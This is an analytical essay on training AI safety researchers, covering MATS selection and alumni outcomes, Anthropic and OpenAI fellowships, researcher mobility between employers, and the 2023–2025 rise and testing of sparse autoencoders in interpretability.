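The analysis is dated 10 May 2026 and has no named author. Whoever wrote it had access to applicants' records and mentors' private ratings, and recommended changes to the next selection round, so it almost certainly comes from inside MATS. Notes about saving things to "project memory" suggest that an AI coding assistant did part of the work. Some summaries in the analysis don't match its tables, and in those cases it is safer to rely on the tables.

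The ratings are weaker evidence of constant quality because the mentors giving them changed. Sixteen of the 23 mentors in winter 2023–24 were new, and MATS has added many more since. A mentor who judges fellows against what they expect from a MATS fellow will give an average one about 7, even if average quality has fallen. Mentors also chose these fellows themselves, so they may be reluctant to rate them poorly.

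The ratings also contain less information than they seem to. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. A table in MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* shows that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in those scores, depending on the cohort. A mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to mark everything up. The average rating might therefore hardly change even if a programme got better at teaching people to run experiments and worse at teaching them to choose problems.

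The ratings also cover a period when the programme barely grew, with four cohorts of 95, 77, 106 and 93 fellows. Cohorts had roughly tripled in size between 2022 and summer 2024, and they grew again in summer 2026, but the summer 2026 fellows had not yet been rated. Even if the scores from these years were perfectly reliable, we could learn little from them about what happens to quality when a programme doubles in size.

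MATS could run a better test fairly cheaply. Fellows write a research plan partway through the programme, and in winter 2023–24 ten alumni graded these plans against a common rubric, with a median score of 76 out of 100. If one group graded plans from several cohorts without knowing which cohort each plan came from, shifts in grading standards between cohorts could not mask a change in quality.

### Can selection protect quality?

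A growing programme might keep its standards up by choosing fellows more carefully, but this is hard mainly because little of what MATS knows about applicants predicts how well they will do.

MATS has long used a general programming test from the company CodeSignal. In three cohorts the test predicted admission well, with admitted applicants outscoring rejected ones in 70% to 78% of pairs. But among those admitted, scores barely correlated with mentors' later ratings. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

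That may go too far. Nearly all the fellows MATS accepts program well, so small differences in programming skill won't explain much about who does best. In winter 2023–24, 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. The test could still be useful for screening out people who can't program at all, but the data do show that MATS gains little by preferring an excellent score to a good one.

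Application data as a whole do somewhat better. MATS summarises the share of the variation in ratings that they explain as less than 25%, which is wrong for two of the three cohorts (8%, 34% and 26%). The summary may still be closer to the truth than the table. Each regression covers only 55 to 67 people, and with so few, even useless predictors appear to explain something. With *k* random predictors and *n* people, the expected share is

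*k* ÷ (*n* − 1)

The two later regressions seem to use seven to nine predictors. With 67 people, that many predictors would explain 11% to 14% of the variation by chance alone. The standard correction lowers the 34% to about 25%, the 26% to between 12% and 15%, and the 8% to almost zero.

MATS has since added a test of research taste. MATS reports that in summer 2026, mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the test's top band as people they might take, compared with 12% of those in the bottom band. The coding test also looked good when mentors were selecting applicants, so the taste test will have to be judged on how its high scorers perform.

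Better selection may not improve quality much. MATS moved part of its reviewing from individual streams to a central team for winter 2025–26, and ratings did not visibly rise. According to the analysis, the pool of applicants limits quality more than the method of choosing among them. If so, the fivefold rise in applications since winter 2023–24 may have helped maintain standards more than any test did, provided the extra applicants include some very good ones. Kidd said that people who arrive with research experience do much better on average. A funder can look for people who already have that experience, but can't create it in a few months.

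### Where alumni go

In 2025 MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had finished before that year were working on AI safety or security. By December 2026 MATS put the figure at 75%, now for everyone who had finished before 2026. Part of the difference may come from recent alumni who are still looking for work. MATS had 446 alumni at the end of 2025, about 183 of whom had finished that year. If the older group stayed at 80%, the share among the newer group would be

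(0.75 × 446 − 0.80 × 263) ÷ 183 ≈ 68%

That would be a noticeable drop, but rounding alone could shift it by several points, and some earlier alumni may have left the field. It is also unclear how MATS counts people it has lost touch with.

Some of these people would have entered the field anyway. When MATS asked the winter 2023–24 fellows what they would otherwise be doing, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said independent alignment research with one. Another 21% said they would be working on something unrelated at a technology company. MATS brought in new people, but for more than a third of the fellows it only made them better or faster at work they had already chosen.

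The 2025 alumni survey gives more detail. It had 123 respondents, about 28% of all alumni if MATS invited everyone. The results below are for the 106 respondents linked to a cohort, and combine people who did and didn't take the extension.

| Cohort | Respondents | Published since MATS | Published at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 10 | 70% | 30% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | 100% | 70% |
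| Summer 2024 | 23 | 74% | 43% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 36% | 18% |

From winter 2023–24 onwards, each cohort has fewer top publications than the one before, mostly because later cohorts have had less time to publish rather than because quality fell. The last cohort finished only weeks before the survey, or was still finishing, and conferences take months to review papers. The oldest cohort had the most time but did no better than the fourth, though with ten respondents a few answers make a large difference.

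The survey results also depend on who answered. Only 10 of the 63 fellows from winter 2023–24 responded, compared with 30 of 77 from a year later. People who have left the field are probably the least likely to reply, which would make older cohorts look better than they were. The survey's employment figures are even harder to use. MATS reports that all 18 respondents from the summer 2025 extension were working at a leading AI company and 94% at an AI safety organisation. These figures are very unlikely to be right, because the respondents had only just begun a further stint at MATS.

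MATS had counted at least 150 papers from 446 fellows in total by around the end of 2025, and at least 215 from 630 by August 2026. Both come to 0.34 papers per fellow, so the newest and largest intakes have not yet pulled the average down. But AI tools made papers quicker to write over the same period, so the steady average might hide some decline. The average is well below the 0.6 papers per fellow in Nanda's stream, though it includes fellows in areas such as governance, who may have less reason to write papers.

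Papers mostly show that someone has become a contributor. The best evidence about higher levels comes from winter 2023–24, when mentors assessed what 56 fellows could achieve within a year. They thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team, and only 16% could found a research organisation, which is probably the closest of the three to what a supervisor does. The real shares were likely lower, because the mentors were judging potential and liked their fellows.

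Fellows' own assessments fit the idea that research taste is slow to learn. Over ten weeks, they reported gaining 1.9 points out of 10 in breadth of knowledge, 1.5 in technical depth and 1.4 in research taste. The differences are small, though, and people find it hard to rate their own taste.

### People who do several fellowships

In a count of 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. About 12% had done one beforehand and 11% did one afterwards, with a few in both groups. The count covers perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. People often leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles, so the real share may be higher.

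Repeat fellowships could be a waste, because these fellowships are meant to lead straight to jobs and each repeat place uses mentoring that a newcomer could have had. Some people may also take another fellowship because it pays a stipend while they look for work. If that were common, more funding for fellowships would produce longer queues and few extra researchers.

But three months is very little training compared with a doctorate, and MATS clearly considers 12 weeks too short, since it keeps most of its fellows for at least six more months. Two fellowships may provide less time than one with a long extension, but they can add a second mentor, which may matter a lot if Liénard and colleagues' results apply to these fellowships.

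The value of the second fellowship probably depends on what the person does in it. Someone who chooses their own problem the second time is on the way to becoming independent, while someone who does another starter project from a mentor's list is mostly repeating what they already know. LinkedIn profiles don't show which of these happened, and neither do successful applications. Applicants who return to MATS after a rejection do better than first-timers, but that could be because they have improved or because the most determined people try again.

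For MATS, the order in which people do fellowships points towards training. About 15% of the alumni counted had done another fellowship first, while only 7% did one afterwards. The programmes most often linked with MATS include ARENA, SPAR and AI Safety Camp. SPAR is remote and pays no stipend, and ARENA costs far less per person than MATS. People who learn the basics in these programmes arrive better prepared for the mentored part of their training.

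## Employers, company fellowships and the shortage of supervisors

Most fellows still need supervision when their fellowship ends, so their progress depends partly on who will employ them. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 team leads, founders, funders and others who know what AI safety employers want. It found that many talented juniors were entering the field, but employers had too few senior people to guide them.

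### Why employers turn juniors away

Employers with few supervisors can't spare those supervisors' time for someone who may not work out, so they hire people who can set their own direction and contribute straight away. Promising juniors don't get hired, so they miss the years of practice that would make them supervisors. MATS Research leaves that last step implicit, but the step explains why the shortage might persist even though each employer is acting sensibly.

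This scarcity also affects how employers choose whom to hire. They trust their own experience of working with someone, or a colleague's, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. They would like a mentor to evaluate every fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence in a structured way at the end of the fellowship. These evaluations may help less than employers hope, because the scores MATS mentors already give mostly reflect one overall impression of the fellow.

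Interviewees also said that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision, so it may show only that someone is a contributor. Employers wanted to watch candidates for longer, but some also suggested four-week work trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people. Such trials could find people who are already good but would train hardly anyone.

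One person, John Teichman, conducted all the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report, which contains hardly any numbers. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and it raises money by arguing that the field needs mentored training. The finding about three months counts against MATS's own 12-week programme, which makes it more believable.

The loop is harder to assess because an employer with far more applicants than jobs will be choosy however many supervisors it has, and a lack of supervisors is an easy reason to give for turning people away. Some larger organisations said they had room to grow but couldn't get approval for more staff.

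### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS sorts the people employers want into three types. It introduced them in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024), which draws on 31 earlier interviews.

| Type | What they are good at | How they develop |
|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Running experiments quickly and learning from each result | By doing many experiments while following the field's debates |
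| Connector | Linking theory to experiments and starting new lines of research | By arguing about ideas with many experts over a long time |
| Amplifier | Managing people and projects, and communicating | Through ordinary work experience, often in other fields |

These types describe what a person is good at, while "contributor", "independent researcher" and "supervisor" describe how experienced they are. A new iterator is a contributor, and some iterators later lead teams. The 2024 list of iterators includes Nanda and Olah, so people can evidently develop good research taste by running many experiments.

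In 2024 yams and colleagues thought iterators were fairly easy to produce. Given a problem and a supportive community, someone with proven technical ability could become useful relatively quickly, though an iterator hired from outside AI safety could still need six months or more to learn the field. Connectors took much longer to develop and produced little along the way. They were also hard to identify, and the method most interviewees trusted was to have several experts talk with a candidate over weeks.

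In the same report, MATS said that it usually takes years to learn to contribute meaningfully to AI safety, and it attributed much of the early success of its ten-week research phase to identifying good people. It found that choosing applicants who were already 90% of the way there was more reliable than training even a very fast learner from scratch. The experience of Nanda's newcomers suggests that MATS was too pessimistic about how quickly people can learn to contribute, at least now that AI tools help with the coding.

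Amplifiers are the easiest type to get with money, because companies everywhere train managers. Organisations often successfully hired amplifiers who had little background in AI safety. If an amplifier takes over schedules, personnel problems and project planning, a senior researcher has more time to discuss experiments. MATS's research managers do something similar. But an amplifier usually can't tell which experiment is worth running. Several growing organisations were happy to hire managers without strong research vision because their existing leaders already had it. Hiring amplifiers therefore helps organisations make better use of their experienced researchers, but doesn't replace them.

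In 2024, most employers wanted iterators, and few wanted connectors without an excellent record. Small organisations were usually built around one connector's ideas and didn't need another. By late 2025 employers still preferred iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments. These forecasts may be wrong, and MATS told a reader that it hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 report had held up. But the forecasts fit Africa's advice that funders stop paying for implementation capacity.

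### Anthropic supplies its own mentors

A company with many senior researchers can run a fellowship without recruiting mentors from elsewhere. When Anthropic launched its Fellows Program for AI safety research, it planned a first cohort of 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. They would work full-time for six months under the company's researchers, and each would aim to finish a paper as first or joint first author. The company had already completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year.

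The programme now lasts four months and has grown quickly. Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and develop it with the mentor.

Fellows receive $3,850 a week, as Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, reported. That comes to a little over $65,000 for a 17-week placement. Anthropic also provides about $15,000 of computing power a month. The direct cost of one place is therefore roughly

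(17 × $3,850) + (4 × $15,000) = $65,450 + $60,000 ≈ $125,000

This is about $7,400 a week, twice the $3,600 that MATS will spend on a fellow's stipend and computing in summer 2027. The estimate leaves out office space, administration and the mentor's time.

The mentor's time is the scarcest part of the fellowship, but it would add little to the cost. Suppose a mentor spends two hours a week with each fellow, the median at MATS in winter 2023–24, and costs $250 an hour, equivalent to a salary of $500,000 for 2,000 hours of work. Over 17 weeks that comes to $8,500 per fellow, or about 7% of the other costs. This estimate leaves out the value of the research that mentors could otherwise have done.

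More than 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship. That falls short of the original aim of a paper for everyone, although the programme is now two months shorter and some fellows may not have had time to publish. More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at Anthropic, and others joined other organisations. If Anthropic counted only the people it hired, each would have cost it at most

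$125,000 ÷ 0.35 ≈ $360,000

Anthropic also gets the other fellows' research for that money.

The hiring rate is better evidence of ability than a publication count, because Anthropic had watched these people work for four months before it hired them. As with Nanda's alumni, though, a company job doesn't show that someone has become independent. The hiring rate is also weak evidence of how much the fellowship taught them. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, which would be about 30 people, chosen even more strictly than MATS fellows. Anthropic doesn't require a doctorate or experience in machine learning, but it can pick people who have already excelled at something else.

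Even so, the programme's growth is evidence that the number of supervisors doesn't strictly limit how many people can be trained. Anthropic found mentors for 200 people in under two years, presumably because it wanted their research and hoped to hire some of them. A nonprofit has less reason to train junior researchers who may leave for a company that pays more. Fellows in the first cohort weren't formally Anthropic employees, so a fellowship may also let a team that has time to supervise more people take them on when it can't get approval for permanent jobs.

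However, not all of this mentoring is additional, because Anthropic's researchers also mentor at MATS and have limited time. If the company's fellowship draws them away from MATS, total mentoring will have grown by less than the amount 200 fellows receive.

### Two interpretability projects by fellows

Fellows' interpretability work includes open-source tools for making attribution graphs, which are partial maps of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. To make one, a researcher replaces parts of the model with simpler components that split its activity into features people can try to label. The software estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, then removes the weak connections. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may activate features for Texas before it answers "Austin". The researcher can test whether the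 answer depends on those features by replacing them with California ones and checking whether it changes to "Sacramento".

Anthropic's interpretability team published this method in March 2025, so the company overstates its fellows' part when it credits them with introducing the method as well as releasing it. Two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, then built a public library that applied the method to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their mentors, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, had helped develop the method. The nonprofit Decode Research built a website where people can view and annotate the graphs it produces.

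This project suited people at the contributor level. The mentors already knew that the method worked and what a useful tool had to do, so the fellows could concentrate on building it. Other researchers can now trace circuits without repeating that work, so the tools are more useful to the field than many papers.

Anthropic also lists persona vectors among its fellows' work. The method builds on the subtraction in Nanda's beginner exercise. A researcher names and briefly describes a trait, such as sycophancy. A language model then writes instructions that encourage or discourage the trait, along with questions that might bring it out. The researcher runs a second model under both kinds of instruction and applies the subtraction to its responses with and without the trait.

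Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi, both fellows, did most of the work, and Lindsey was the senior author. They checked that adding a vector made its trait stronger, then used the vectors to see how further training had changed a model's character. They also found that adding the vector for an undesirable trait during training could make the model less likely to acquire that trait, because training no longer had to push the model in that direction. A beginner could compute the vector but would be much less likely to think of using it this way.

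Hanna and Arditi both had research experience before these projects, so neither project shows that four months turns beginners into researchers. Hanna was a doctoral student who had already published on how GPT-2 compares numbers. Arditi had trained in Nanda's stream at MATS, where he led a well-known paper on how models refuse requests. Anthropic's fellowship was his second period of training, with a different mentor. Lindsey helped supervise both projects, so even a large company may rely on a few people for supervision.

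### OpenAI's fellowship

In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship. It runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, nearly a month longer than Anthropic's. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff. They can work remotely or in Berkeley, and OpenAI expects each of them to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset.

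Interpretability isn't on OpenAI's list of priority areas, though the list is open-ended. Fellows get credits to use OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. The lack of internal access matters more for interpretability than for most safety research, because a model's public interface normally returns text without the activations that produced it. Fellows can study open-weight models instead, as the Anthropic fellows did in both projects above.

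OpenAI's fellowship took months to start even after the company had decided to pay for it. Applications closed on May 3, OpenAI had to notify successful applicants by July 25, and work began in mid-September. The fellows started five months after the announcement and will finish ten months after it. Anthropic is quicker, since someone who applied by October 18 could join its January cohort and finish in about May. A funder could shorten the selection process, but would risk choosing weaker candidates.

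The fellowship hasn't finished, so there are no results to compare with Anthropic's. It also depends on OpenAI keeping enough senior safety staff to mentor the fellows. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* notes that the announcement came hours after a New Yorker investigation reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams. Members of those teams may have moved elsewhere in the company. But fellowships add little to the supply of supervisors if a company loses experienced researchers while it trains new ones.

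### Paying for experience from other fields

An employer can pay people who learned to do research elsewhere instead of training juniors. Anthropic will do this in two fellowships that run from January 12 to May 8, 2027. The STEM Fellowship is for people with a doctorate in science or engineering and, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law*, several years of further experience. The other is for philosophers, economists, lawyers and similar experts. Each pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months.

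These sums buy experience quickly, but hardly any of it is for interpretability. Fellows in the second programme will test how well Claude reasons in their field and build environments for training it, according to Anthropic's job posting, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*. STEM fellows will do much the same for science. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that Anthropic already uses datasets from a pilot group of more than 20 STEM fellows to train Claude. A biologist can do this work well because it depends on knowing biology, but would have to learn a new subject before working on interpretability.

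The Anthropic Residency is closer to what a funder of interpretability would want. It is for professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety, and doesn't require a background in machine learning. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months. Each resident gets a mentor, time to study and a computing budget.

| Programme | Length | Pay per week |
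|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship, summer 2027 | 12 weeks | $1,600 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 |
| MATS residency | 6–24 months | $3,000–5,500 |
| Anthropic's STEM and Conceptual Reasoning fellowships | 4 months | $5,800–9,600 |
| Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | $6,700–9,600 |

Anthropic argues that AI research increasingly depends on framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in quantitative fields are often already good at this. It adds that many of today's senior AI researchers began as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. If Anthropic is right, a residency could produce independent researchers much faster than a fellowship for beginners.

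The argument is plausible for some parts of research taste. Good experimental physicists know to look for boring explanations of an exciting result, and they can recognise the signs of a failing project because they have seen enough of them. But their intuitions about which results are promising come from physics and may mislead them in interpretability at first. The success of former physicists in interpretability is weak evidence for the argument, because most of them have had years to adjust and those who failed have probably left the field.

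yams and colleagues were more doubtful. Besides allowing six months or more for outside iterators to learn the field, they thought it nearly impossible to hire a connector for AI safety from the general population. They believed that people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it. Their interviews are from early 2024, and AI tools have since made it easier to learn a new field, but the longest Anthropic placement is still only six months. Applications closed in November 2026, so nobody can yet say how quickly residents will become independent, let alone supervise others.

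Residents also need mentors, at least at first. Potential mentors include Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger, who each lead an alignment team at Anthropic. A professor who needs their help for three months and then guides several junior researchers would soon give more mentoring than they received. One who needs a year of help, or returns to a university job when the placement ends, might not. A funder should therefore judge a residency by how many residents later supervise others in the field, rather than by how famous its applicants are.

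### Moving experts between employers

The fastest way for any one employer to get an experienced interpretability researcher is to hire one from someone else. The new employer gains an expert within weeks, but the field as a whole has no more than before:

*change in experts in the field* = (juniors who become experts) + (experts from other fields who learn the subject) − (experts who leave)

This sum doesn't include moves from one interpretability team to another. Such a move can even reduce training for a while. If a nonprofit's only senior researcher guides four juniors and then leaves for a company, the juniors lose their supervisor immediately, but the company may need months to recruit four others for the researcher to guide.

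Such moves helped staff Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, came from Google DeepMind. In January 2025 Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and others at Apollo Research, then a nonprofit, published a way to split a network's parameters into separate mechanisms. By June, Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey had published an improved version at Goodfire. Within a few months, Apollo had lost three experienced researchers and a promising research programme to Goodfire.

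Such a move can still be good for the field. Goodfire had raised $50 million that April, so it could probably offer more computing power and more colleagues than a small nonprofit. Researchers who move to a company that trains models may also be able to study systems that outsiders can't. Higher pay may keep people in interpretability who would otherwise have left for better-paid work on making models more capable, and over several years it may attract others. But a company may keep more of its results private, and a nonprofit that loses its only supervisor may have to close its training programme.

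Nonprofits would find it expensive to compete on pay. cleverhack lists the MATS residency at $155,000 to $285,000 a year, compared with the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 at Anthropic. These are programmes for people who are mostly new to AI safety, so experts already in demand can presumably ask for more. A nonprofit that wanted to match Anthropic's range would have to pay each person roughly $200,000 more a year:

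$350,000 − $155,000 = $195,000

$500,000 − $285,000 = $215,000

For ten senior researchers, that is about $2 million a year. A philanthropist might reasonably pay it to keep a team together, particularly one that trains many juniors or publishes tools that others use. But companies can raise their own offers in response, and the philanthropist would then pay more for the same ten people. Economists have the same worry about other sciences, where some new money can go into higher pay if the number of researchers can't grow quickly.

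Paying for a few hours of an expert's time may be better value than hiring the expert away. A researcher who stays in their job but spends two hours a week with an outside trainee adds mentoring without taking a supervisor from anyone. MATS already relies on this arrangement, and many of its mentors work at companies. But the employer has to allow it and the researcher has to want to, and someone on a $500,000 salary is unlikely to agree mainly for the money.

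## The rush into sparse autoencoders: did many newcomers produce redundant work?

Even able researchers add little if they all repeat the same work, and this may have happened in interpretability. From late 2023, much of the field took up the same method, sparse autoencoders. By April 2025, several groups had found that simpler methods often worked better for the same tasks, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team had decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

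### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model seems to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in its activations. Researchers think it does this by storing each concept as a direction, a pattern spread across many of the numbers, and letting the directions overlap. Each number therefore contributes to many concepts and is usually hard to interpret by itself.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the model's activations to recover those directions. For each list of activations *x*, it computes a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, most of which should be zero. It then tries to rebuild *x* by adding up the features' directions *d*:

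*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights *W*, the directions *d* and the offsets *b* and *c* to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, and λ sets how heavily it counts. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

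Suppose the activations are two numbers, *x* = (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1 and no offsets, it could describe *x* in several ways.

| Feature strengths | Rebuilt activations | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

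The top two descriptions are both exact, but the one that uses one feature has a lower loss than the one that uses two. The bottom row has the lowest loss because shrinking the strength slightly reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. Training therefore favours short descriptions that are slightly wrong.

Sparse autoencoders used in practice often have between 16,000 and a million features. Researchers usually label a feature by showing a language model the passages that activate it and asking what the passages have in common.

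### Why so many researchers took it up

In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which found interpretable features in a small model. Cunningham and colleagues had reported similar results a few weeks earlier. Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would eventually let them read any activation in any model.

Sparse autoencoders suited beginners because the method fits in a few lines and one graphics card is enough to train a small autoencoder. By the second half of 2024, newcomers could skip the training because Google DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, a large set of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia supplied labels for many of the features.

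Progress was also easy to measure. A new variant counted as an improvement if it reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active features, and its inventor could find out within days. Beginners learn fastest from quick feedback like this. It took much longer to learn whether a better score helped anyone understand a model, and for more than a year few people checked.

| Variant | Date | Origin |
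|---|---|---|
| ReLU (original) | October 4, 2023 | Anthropic |
| ReLU (updated) | April 26, 2024 | Anthropic |
| Gated | May 1, 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| TopK | June 6, 2024 | OpenAI |
| JumpReLU | July 19, 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| BatchTopK | July 19, 2024 | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda |
| *p*-annealing | July 31, 2024 | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Matryoshka | December 19, 2024 | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda |

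Most of these variants change how the autoencoder keeps its descriptions short. TopK, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the few largest strengths. Six of the eight appeared within about three months.

Experienced researchers led this rush. Teams at the three big AI companies produced five of the variants, and Nanda helped with two more. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in an early progress update that its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying the basic science of how they work.

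The field also grew quickly, from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours. In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, 52% of the fellows' presentations featured interpretability. MATS estimated that it had about 60 fellows in a field of roughly 500 technical safety researchers, so its choice of mentors could change what the whole safety field worked on. Even after deciding to reduce interpretability's share, MATS expected it to remain the largest track, with the most interest from applicants and potential mentors.

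These figures overstate how many people work on any one method, because they cover all of interpretability and people use the label loosely. For example, one of the 137 projects SPAR listed for spring 2026, on detecting signs of deception inside a model, has the tags "alignment" and "AI control" as well as "mechanistic interpretability", and its description doesn't mention autoencoders. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg's December 2026 analysis of projects at MATS, SPAR and two other programmes, describes each fellowship project as a bet. If a programme's mentors mostly favour one method, many of its projects are bets on that same method.

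Published papers give a better sense of the crowding. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) cite about 15 papers from 2024 that improved, trained, studied or benchmarked sparse autoencoders. They list only three in which autoencoders helped with a practical task, and knew of only two reporting that they didn't help. The list of 15 isn't complete, but these counts suggest that researchers put far more effort into developing the method than into checking whether it was useful.

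### The tests of 2025

Kantamneni and Engels tested sparse autoencoders on probing, using 113 yes-or-no datasets. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to predict a property of a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each autoencoder probe, they picked the features (usually 16 or 128) whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, that used the model's activations directly.

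Anyone who tries enough probes will find one that wins by luck. To guard against this, the researchers chose the method that did best on separate validation data for each dataset, and compared the results with and without autoencoder probes among the options. When training data were plentiful, they ended up choosing an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered average performance. They then made the task harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples or making one answer rare. They also flipped up to half the labels, and for this test compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. Autoencoders gave no meaningful advantage on average in any of these conditions.

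They did even worse when the test examples differed from the training examples. A language model had labelled one feature as detecting mentions of living rooms. Given one English sentence with the phrase "living room" and one without, the feature ranked them correctly 99% of the time. With French translations of the sentences, that fell to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. The feature responded mainly to the English words rather than to the concept in its label.

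Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the choice of baseline could easily produce such a result. Their ordinary autoencoder probes, which used only the last token (a word or part of a word) of each text, beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The win rate rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes used the whole text while the baselines still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines also had a good way to use the whole text.

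The follow-up post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a pattern. The researchers repeatedly believed promising results for autoencoders at first, but the results disappeared when they looked for a strong baseline. They had wanted the method to work, and their results were much more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

The paper also compared all eight variants in the table. The newer ones, which followed more than a year of design work, did slightly better at probing, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

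Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested ways of steering a model. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope's own features, which should have favoured autoencoders. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

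score = 3 ÷ (1/*concept* + 1/*instruction* + 1/*fluency*)

The score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the score zero. A method therefore can't score well by inserting the concept into nonsense. Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were worse at both steering and detecting concepts than even subtracting averages, the method used in Nanda's beginner exercise.

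That comparison may have been too harsh. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got autoencoders to steer nearly as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark by using a supervised procedure to select and label features. Part of the failure in 2025 therefore came from how people chose features. But the supervised procedure gives up some of what had attracted researchers to autoencoders, which was partly the prospect of finding concepts without supervision.

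Other researchers tested whether autoencoders find the same features each time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features matched across runs. The original ReLU design was more consistent than TopK, a newer design meant to improve on it. Eight months earlier, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that training was robust across two random seeds. The findings could both be right, since two autoencoders can reach similar scores with different features.

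*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) suggests the problem is less serious. The features that reappear across runs contribute most to reconstructing activations and predicting text, while those that don't reappear contribute little individually. In an artificial case where the researchers knew the true features, the autoencoders reliably found the right low-dimensional space but divided it up differently each time. This can happen because, as in the example above, many sets of three directions could describe the same plane about equally well. A researcher can therefore treat an autoencoder's features as a useful description of a model, but shouldn't assume that the model uses exactly those features.

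### Google DeepMind changes course

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to a safety application. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect when a user wants help with something harmful, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources. The test examples included unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as requests to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

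They expected a probe built from a few readable features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so do better on new examples. Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but its performance dropped clearly on the new examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

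They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. These did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder discards information needed for the task. For a real model, nobody knows in advance what the missing part contains, so a small error may not be as harmless as it looked in the numerical example.

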